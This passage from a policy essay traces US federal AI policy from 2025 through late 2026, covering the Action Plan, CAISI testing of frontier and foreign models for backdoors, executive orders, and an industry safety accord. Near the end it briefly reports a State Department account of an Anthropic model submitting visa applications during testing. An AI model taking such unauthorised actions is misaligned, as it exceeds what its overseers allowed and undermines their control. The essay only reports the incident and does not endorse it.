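M-25-21 is much stronger evidence, because testing and stop-use rules slow adoption. Two statutes required OMB to issue some guidance, but Friedler and Selbst trace the instruction to set minimum safeguards to Biden's order. After Trump revoked that order, Vought could probably have dropped most of the safeguards, but he kept them. Before the election, Kak had predicted that repeal would feel like "going back to ground zero". She was largely wrong about the government's own AI but right about the developers of the largest models, because in early 2025 they again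 had no general federal duty to report on safety.

### Why the position changed

OpenAI released ChatGPT in November 2022, almost two years after Trump left office, and Friedler and Selbst describe the "flurry" of White House activity that followed. Generative AI helps explain why free speech became part of AI policy. Chatbots answer political questions, unlike software that flags benefit claims, and by 2025 Musk, then a Trump adviser, was warning of "woke AI". Generative AI explains much less about safety policy, since Biden responded to the same technology by imposing reporting duties, and Trump himself found it frightening.

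Partisan reaction explains more. Writing for the free-market R Street Institute in *GOP platform distinguishes party from Democrats on tech matters*, Adam Thierer called the platform's promise "an unsurprising backlash" to Biden's attempt to make AI law by decree. The timing fits, since Trump made his promise so soon after Biden signed the order. So do the cuts in M-25-21, which dropped the words "equity" and "bias" but kept most of the machinery. Republican voters do not seem to have been demanding an AI race. In a June 2024 AI Policy Institute poll reported by TIME, 75% of them preferred a careful, controlled approach to AI, the same share as among Democrats.

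But Trump would probably have opposed the reporting duty even without a partisan quarrel. His first administration had told regulators to consider not regulating AI, and Szabo's 2024 argument about burdens and China was similar to the one Kratsios had made in 2019. Some investors also opposed regulation. In December 2023 Ben Horowitz, a prominent venture capitalist, attacked the regulation of "math, FLOPs and R&D", a reference to the computing thresholds, and said his firm would support like-minded candidates. Trump said on Paul's podcast that "tech guys" in California had given his campaign $12 million. Neither remark proves that donors changed Trump's policy, which he had announced six months before the podcast.

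A simpler explanation for the continuity is that some of the same people were involved. Lynne Parker, who presented the OMB memoranda for the White House, had worked on AI policy in Trump's first administration and then in Biden's. Kratsios also returned as one of the three officials responsible for the Action Plan.

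## The July 2025 Action Plan and the return of safety testing

The White House published the Action Plan on 23 July 2025, a day after the deadline in the January order. Michael Kratsios signed it with David Sacks, Trump's special adviser for AI and crypto, and Marco Rubio, the national security adviser. In the introduction to the plan, *Winning the Race* (2025), the three officials write that the United States "is in a race to achieve global dominance" in AI. They argue that whoever has the largest AI ecosystem will set the world's standards and gain broad economic and military benefits, so America and its allies must win, as America won the space race.

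The Action Plan's introduction refers only to "competitors", but later chapters name China. They contrast America's stagnant energy capacity with China's growing grid, and criticize Chinese companies for trying to shape international standards on facial recognition. *White House Releases Artificial Intelligence Action Plan* (Ford, 2025) also describes the policy as a race with China.

The space race is an awkward comparison because it had a clear goal, landing on the moon, whereas the Plan doesn't define what would count as winning in AI, so the argument for hurrying can be made indefinitely. The point about standards is stronger. Once a country's hospitals and banks run on one supplier's chips and software, switching is expensive, so an early lead can last for years.

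### Three pillars

The Plan groups its recommendations under three "pillars":

- Innovation: repeal rules that hinder AI, review Federal Trade Commission cases begun under Biden, support models that anyone can download, retrain workers and use more AI in government.
- Infrastructure: speed up permits for data centres and chip factories, expand the power grid, and train electricians and other skilled workers.
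- International diplomacy and security: sell complete packages of American AI to allies, enforce controls on chip exports, and test frontier models (the most capable general-purpose models of their time) for national security risks.

Most of these are instructions or suggestions to federal agencies. AGORA's *2025 AI Action Plan* (2025), an entry in a database of AI laws and policies, classes the Plan as applying mainly to government rather than to the private sector. The Plan would affect states through their budgets, because agencies were to consider a state's AI rules when awarding money. But it also says the federal government should not interfere with "states' rights to pass prudent laws".

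The Action Plan repeats the first-term argument about trust, attributing slow adoption in fields such as healthcare partly to distrust of the technology and a lack of clear standards for managing risk. Its proposed remedies include national standards and a "try-first" culture in which companies test AI tools quickly under a regulator's supervision.

### "Trustworthy" in a new sense

The Plan brings back the word "trustworthy" in a passage about ideological bias. It states that AI systems must pursue "objective truth rather than social engineering agendas" and that they must be trustworthy because they shape how Americans consume information. This meaning is narrower than the 2020 order's, which counted accuracy as only one part of trustworthiness.

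Two measures follow from it. The first is an instruction to NIST to remove references to misinformation, climate change, and diversity, equity and inclusion (DEI) from its AI Risk Management Framework, a voluntary 2023 guide that companies and agencies use to find and reduce the risks of their systems. One part of the framework, for example, asks organisations to prioritise workforce diversity when they manage AI risks. The instruction does not mention harmful bias, which the framework discusses at greater length, so NIST could comply and still advise developers to look for unequal results. The Plan sets no deadline for the revision.

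The Plan recommends removing references to misinformation from NIST's AI Risk Management Framework, which seems inconsistent with Trump's fear that a fake video could start a nuclear war. The Plan does address deepfakes, but mainly as false evidence in court.

The second measure is a purchasing rule, which Trump put into an executive order the same day. Its stated purpose, in the Federal Register's *Preventing Woke AI in the Federal Government* (2025), is to stop the government buying models that "sacrifice truthfulness and accuracy to ideological agendas". Executive Order 14319 describes itself as building on the 2020 order and makes it national policy to promote "trustworthy AI". Agencies may buy only large language models, the systems behind chatbots, whose developers follow two principles:

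1. Truth-seeking: the model answers factual questions truthfully and acknowledges uncertainty where the evidence is incomplete or contradictory.
2. Ideological neutrality: the model does not manipulate its answers in favour of "dogmas such as DEI", and its developer does not deliberately build in partisan judgments unless the user asks for them or can readily see them.

Suppose the benefits agency from the earlier example buys a chatbot to answer claimants' questions. The chatbot would breach the first principle if it gave Spanish speakers false information about deadlines, and the second if it had hidden instructions to promote one party's welfare policy. If the supplier didn't fix the problem within a reasonable time, the agency could cancel the contract and charge the supplier for removing the system. Neither principle would help the Spanish-speaking claimant whose valid claim the older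 software flagged, because that software isn't a language model.

Because the second principle makes an exception for judgments that users can see, it is partly a disclosure rule. Trump told OMB to let suppliers comply by disclosing documents such as the system prompt (the standing instructions a developer gives a model), and to avoid demanding the model's weights where practicable. OMB issued its guidance on 11 December 2025, three weeks late, as memorandum M-26-04. Its title, *Increasing Public Trust in Artificial Intelligence Through Unbiased AI Principles*, revives another first-term phrase. Agencies must obtain basic documentation from suppliers, such as a usage policy and a description of the model, and users must have a way to report bad answers. Under the order, agencies then had 90 days, until 11 March 2026, to adopt purchasing procedures.

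In Brookings' *What to make of the Trump administration's AI action plan*, Sorelle Friedler, who had compared the two sets of OMB memoranda, called free speech an important goal but described the measures as a plan to interfere with private companies' decisions about speech. The order partly addresses this objection by stating that the government should be "hesitant to regulate" models in the private marketplace but can choose what it buys for itself. That is a fair answer, since any buyer may demand accuracy, but it is weaker where a company sells the same model to everyone, because changing it for one very large customer may change it for all of them. The order is also not neutral about ideology, since it lists "unconscious bias" and "systemic racism" among the concepts that DEI introduces into AI, though researchers study both as factual questions.

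The examples in the order are better evidence of a problem. One image model, for instance, changed the race or sex of popes and Vikings. Its developer had plainly put another aim ahead of accuracy, so a truthfulness rule is a reasonable response.

### What the Plan does about safety

The Plan is much more specific about safety than the January order. Its introduction calls for "constant vigilance" against misuse, theft and unforeseen dangers. A later chapter acknowledges that the workings of frontier systems are "poorly understood" and that experts "often cannot explain why a model produced a specific output". NIST had made a similar admission in 2019. The Plan proposes a research programme to address the problem.

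The Defense Department's research agency, DARPA, is to run the program with two civilian partners. It will cover interpretability (what happens inside a model), control (keeping a system within set limits even when it behaves unexpectedly), and adversarial robustness (withstanding deliberate attempts to make a system fail). The stated reason is that military commanders can't rely on unpredictable systems where lives are at stake. Better understanding would also help a hospital or a benefits office, but that argument is not in the Plan.

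One of DARPA's partners is the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) at NIST. Until June 2025 it was the US AI Safety Institute. Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick dropped "safety" from the name and complained that officials had used national security as a pretext for censorship and regulation, but he kept the centre's work on security. Seven weeks later the Plan gave it a large role. CAISI was to:

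- test frontier models, together with their developers, for help with cyberattacks and with chemical, biological, radiological, nuclear or explosive weapons;
- examine foreign models for hidden "backdoors" and other malicious behaviour;
- check Chinese models for censorship and Communist Party talking points;
- help other agencies to evaluate the AI they use.

In a cyber test, evaluators might give a model a copy of a hospital's software with a known flaw and measure whether it can find the flaw and break in unaided. The Plan argues that because America leads the AI race, the dangers of its models are "likely to be a preview" of what adversaries will soon have. This gives officials who care only about dominance a reason to fund safety testing. But the Plan leaves the tests dependent on developers' cooperation, whereas Biden's order had at least required companies to hand over their own results.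 The Plan also does not explain what should happen if a model performs well enough to be dangerous.

In September 2025, two months after the Action Plan, CAISI published tests of models from the Chinese company DeepSeek. It found that they were easier to misuse than American models and repeated misleading Chinese Communist Party narratives more often.

The Plan's firmest safety measure concerns companies that make DNA to order, which a customer could use to build a dangerous virus. Screening means comparing each ordered sequence with those of known threats and checking who the customer is. The Plan would require every institution that receives federal research money to use suppliers that screen, and would enforce the rule instead of accepting a supplier's word. The rule would not cover privately funded laboratories. Suppliers would also share data, which could stop a customer refused by one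 company from going to another. Biden's order, which the Plan condemned, had also tied research funding to screening, so the Plan strengthened one of that order's policies.

The last part covers incident response and is meant to limit the damage to critical services when an AI system fails. NIST is to help add AI to the standards and equipment of the teams that deal with cyberattacks, and the federal cybersecurity agency is to revise its playbooks so that security chiefs consult AI officials. Agencies are to encourage companies to share information about weaknesses in AI systems, but developers have no duty to report an accident.

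### Whom the Plan protects

The first-term orders focused on Americans' rights, above all privacy, civil liberties and, in 2020, civil rights. The Plan protects Americans chiefly as workers, speakers and possible victims of an attack. It mentions privacy and civil liberties when it calls for larger scientific datasets, and it requires the government's AI purchasing system to comply with privacy law, but it does not mention civil rights. It goes further than the 2019 order on work, with money to retrain people whom AI displaces and a research hub to study AI's effect on jobs, although the introduction also promises that AI will complement Americans' work, "not replacing it".

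The White House's *Wide Acclaim for President Trump’s Visionary AI Action Plan* (2025) collects industry praise for the Plan. The chip designer Arm praised it on data centres and exports, and Business Roundtable on permits and training. Aaron Levie, who runs the software company Box, called the Plan "quite strong" and praised its focus on AI's benefits. The White House chose these comments, so they are poor evidence of general opinion, but they show what the companies valued. None of them mentions the safety chapters.

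### December 2025: the order against state laws

Trump's next major order, *Ensuring a National Policy Framework for Artificial Intelligence* (Executive Order 14365, Federal Register, 2025), still describes America in its purpose section as "in a race with adversaries for supremacy". Its policy is to "sustain and enhance" American dominance through a "minimally burdensome" national framework. The order now treats the states as the main barrier and largely drops the Plan's respect for their "prudent laws".

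A president cannot repeal a state law, so Trump put pressure on the states. The attorney general had 30 days to set up a task force to challenge state AI laws in court, and the Commerce Department had 90 days to list the most burdensome ones. States with laws on the list would lose some federal broadband money. Trump also told his advisers to draft a law for Congress that would override conflicting state rules, except those on child safety, data centres and states' own use of AI.

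The order's main example is a Colorado law against algorithmic discrimination, which it says "may even force AI models to produce false results". That could happen if a law demanded equal outcomes for groups that really differ. In the benefits example, however, the software wrongly flagged 15% of valid Spanish claims and 4% of valid English ones. Retraining it to reach 4% for both would remove 2,200 errors, making it both fairer and more accurate.

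### June 2026: access before release

Six months later, Trump addressed the dangers of the most capable models in Executive Order 14409 of 2 June 2026, *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (Federal Register, 2026). The order repeats that America leads because "we refuse to stifle this innovation", but adds that advanced AI brings "new national security considerations". Its stated policy is to promote "AI innovation and security" by working with the private sector.

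Under the order, the National Security Agency (NSA) uses a classified test of cyber capabilities to help decide which systems count as "covered frontier models". Developers can choose to give the government access to such a model for up to 30 days before they release it to other trusted partners. The government and the developer also choose partners together, so that operators of critical infrastructure can use the model to strengthen their defences early.

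The order adopts the Plan's idea of testing with developers but narrows it to cyber risk and puts an intelligence agency in charge. It gives CAISI no role by name, though NIST's director is among those consulted. It also states that the section does not authorize mandatory licensing. The White House's *President Donald J. Trump Promotes Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* contrasts this partnership with Biden's "top-down regulatory approach".

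The lobbying firm BGR calls the order a scaled-back version of one that Trump rejected on 21 May, hours before he was due to sign it (*Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security Executive Order*, 2026). He reportedly rejected it after Sacks raised concerns. Lawfare, a legal publication, found the final text nearly identical to a draft that Politico published on 22 May. Both accounts can be right only if Politico had a later draft than the one Trump rejected. BGR considered a voluntary framework "a workable starting point".

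Government intervention soon made the approach look less voluntary. On 12 June the Commerce Department used export controls to make Anthropic withdraw its two most advanced models, which returned on 1 July. OpenAI initially limited the release of GPT-5.6 at the government's request. An October 2026 Lawfare analysis, *The Many Open Questions About the Trump Administration's New De Facto AI Model Licensing System*, treats these events as licensing in practice. The order's ban on licensing does not prevent this, because it limits only what that section authorises, not agencies' other legal powers. Developers may find such discretion harder to plan for than a published rule.

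### Autumn 2026: "super intelligence", guardrails and auditors

On 14 September, Trump called fears that AI would destroy humanity a "hoax", the Associated Press reported. Two weeks later he ordered agencies to replace the term "artificial intelligence" with "super intelligence", according to the White House's *President Donald J. Trump Inaugurates The Era of Super Intelligence* (2026). The legal definition stayed the same for the time being, and Kratsios had 60 days to draft a new one for Congress (Stanciuc, *Trump orders US agencies to call AI ‘super intelligence’*, 2026). Politico, quoted in Political Wire's *Trump Signs Order Renaming AI to ‘Super Intelligence’* (2026), called the order an effort to rebrand the technology "amid calls to rein in its development".

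The accord that accompanied the order matters more for safety. Leaders of Google, Anthropic, Meta, OpenAI, Nvidia and Elon Musk's AI business signed it. Robles (2026) reported in *White House unveils ‘super intelligence’ executive order and industry accord* that Vice President Vance used the occasion to praise working with AI companies instead of regulating them.

In October Trump created a "Super Intelligence Force", led by the director of national intelligence and the chairman of the Federal Trade Commission, according to *Trump unveils AI task force* (Ruberry, 2026). An accident prompted its first action. A State Department spokesman said that an Anthropic model had submitted visa applications during testing, according to *Trump AI directive sparks questions* (Gold, 2026). The task force then asked much more of developers than the Action Plan had. It told AI companies to report such incidents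 and warned that "a failure to take responsibility will not be tolerated", according to *Super Intelligence Force starts work with a 120-day clock* (Stan, 2026).

In early November, Trump told reporters "I don't mind guardrails", provided they did not leave America far behind China, according to Reuters. On 19 November, he told foreign leaders that AI's "bad elements" needed careful management but that "we oppose any form of robust regulation", Bloomberg reported. The two positions are compatible if "guardrails" means promises by companies or decisions by officials in particular cases, and "regulation" means general rules. His administration had taken roughly that approach since June.

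The accord originally had no dates. On 3 December the companies agreed to the following, as set out by Stan (2026), in *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’*:

| What each company promised | By when |
|---|---|
| Set up its own team to watch over the safety of its models | End of December 2026 |
| Engage an outside auditor | End of December 2026 |
| Set out a timetable for technical safety controls | End of December 2026 |
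| Adopt minimum internal standards for those controls | End of January 2027 |
| Try to convene independent board members to check that it is complying | End of January 2027 |

Semafor, quoted in Political Wire's *Trump AI Task Force Sets First Safety Control Deadlines* (2026), concluded that the meeting "adds heft" to a nonbinding accord. The deadlines do make broken commitments easier to notice. But each company chooses its own auditor and writes its own minimum standards, and none of the five commitments requires it to publish the auditor's findings. The auditors also have no deadline, so a board committee could meet in January to review compliance before the audit is finished.
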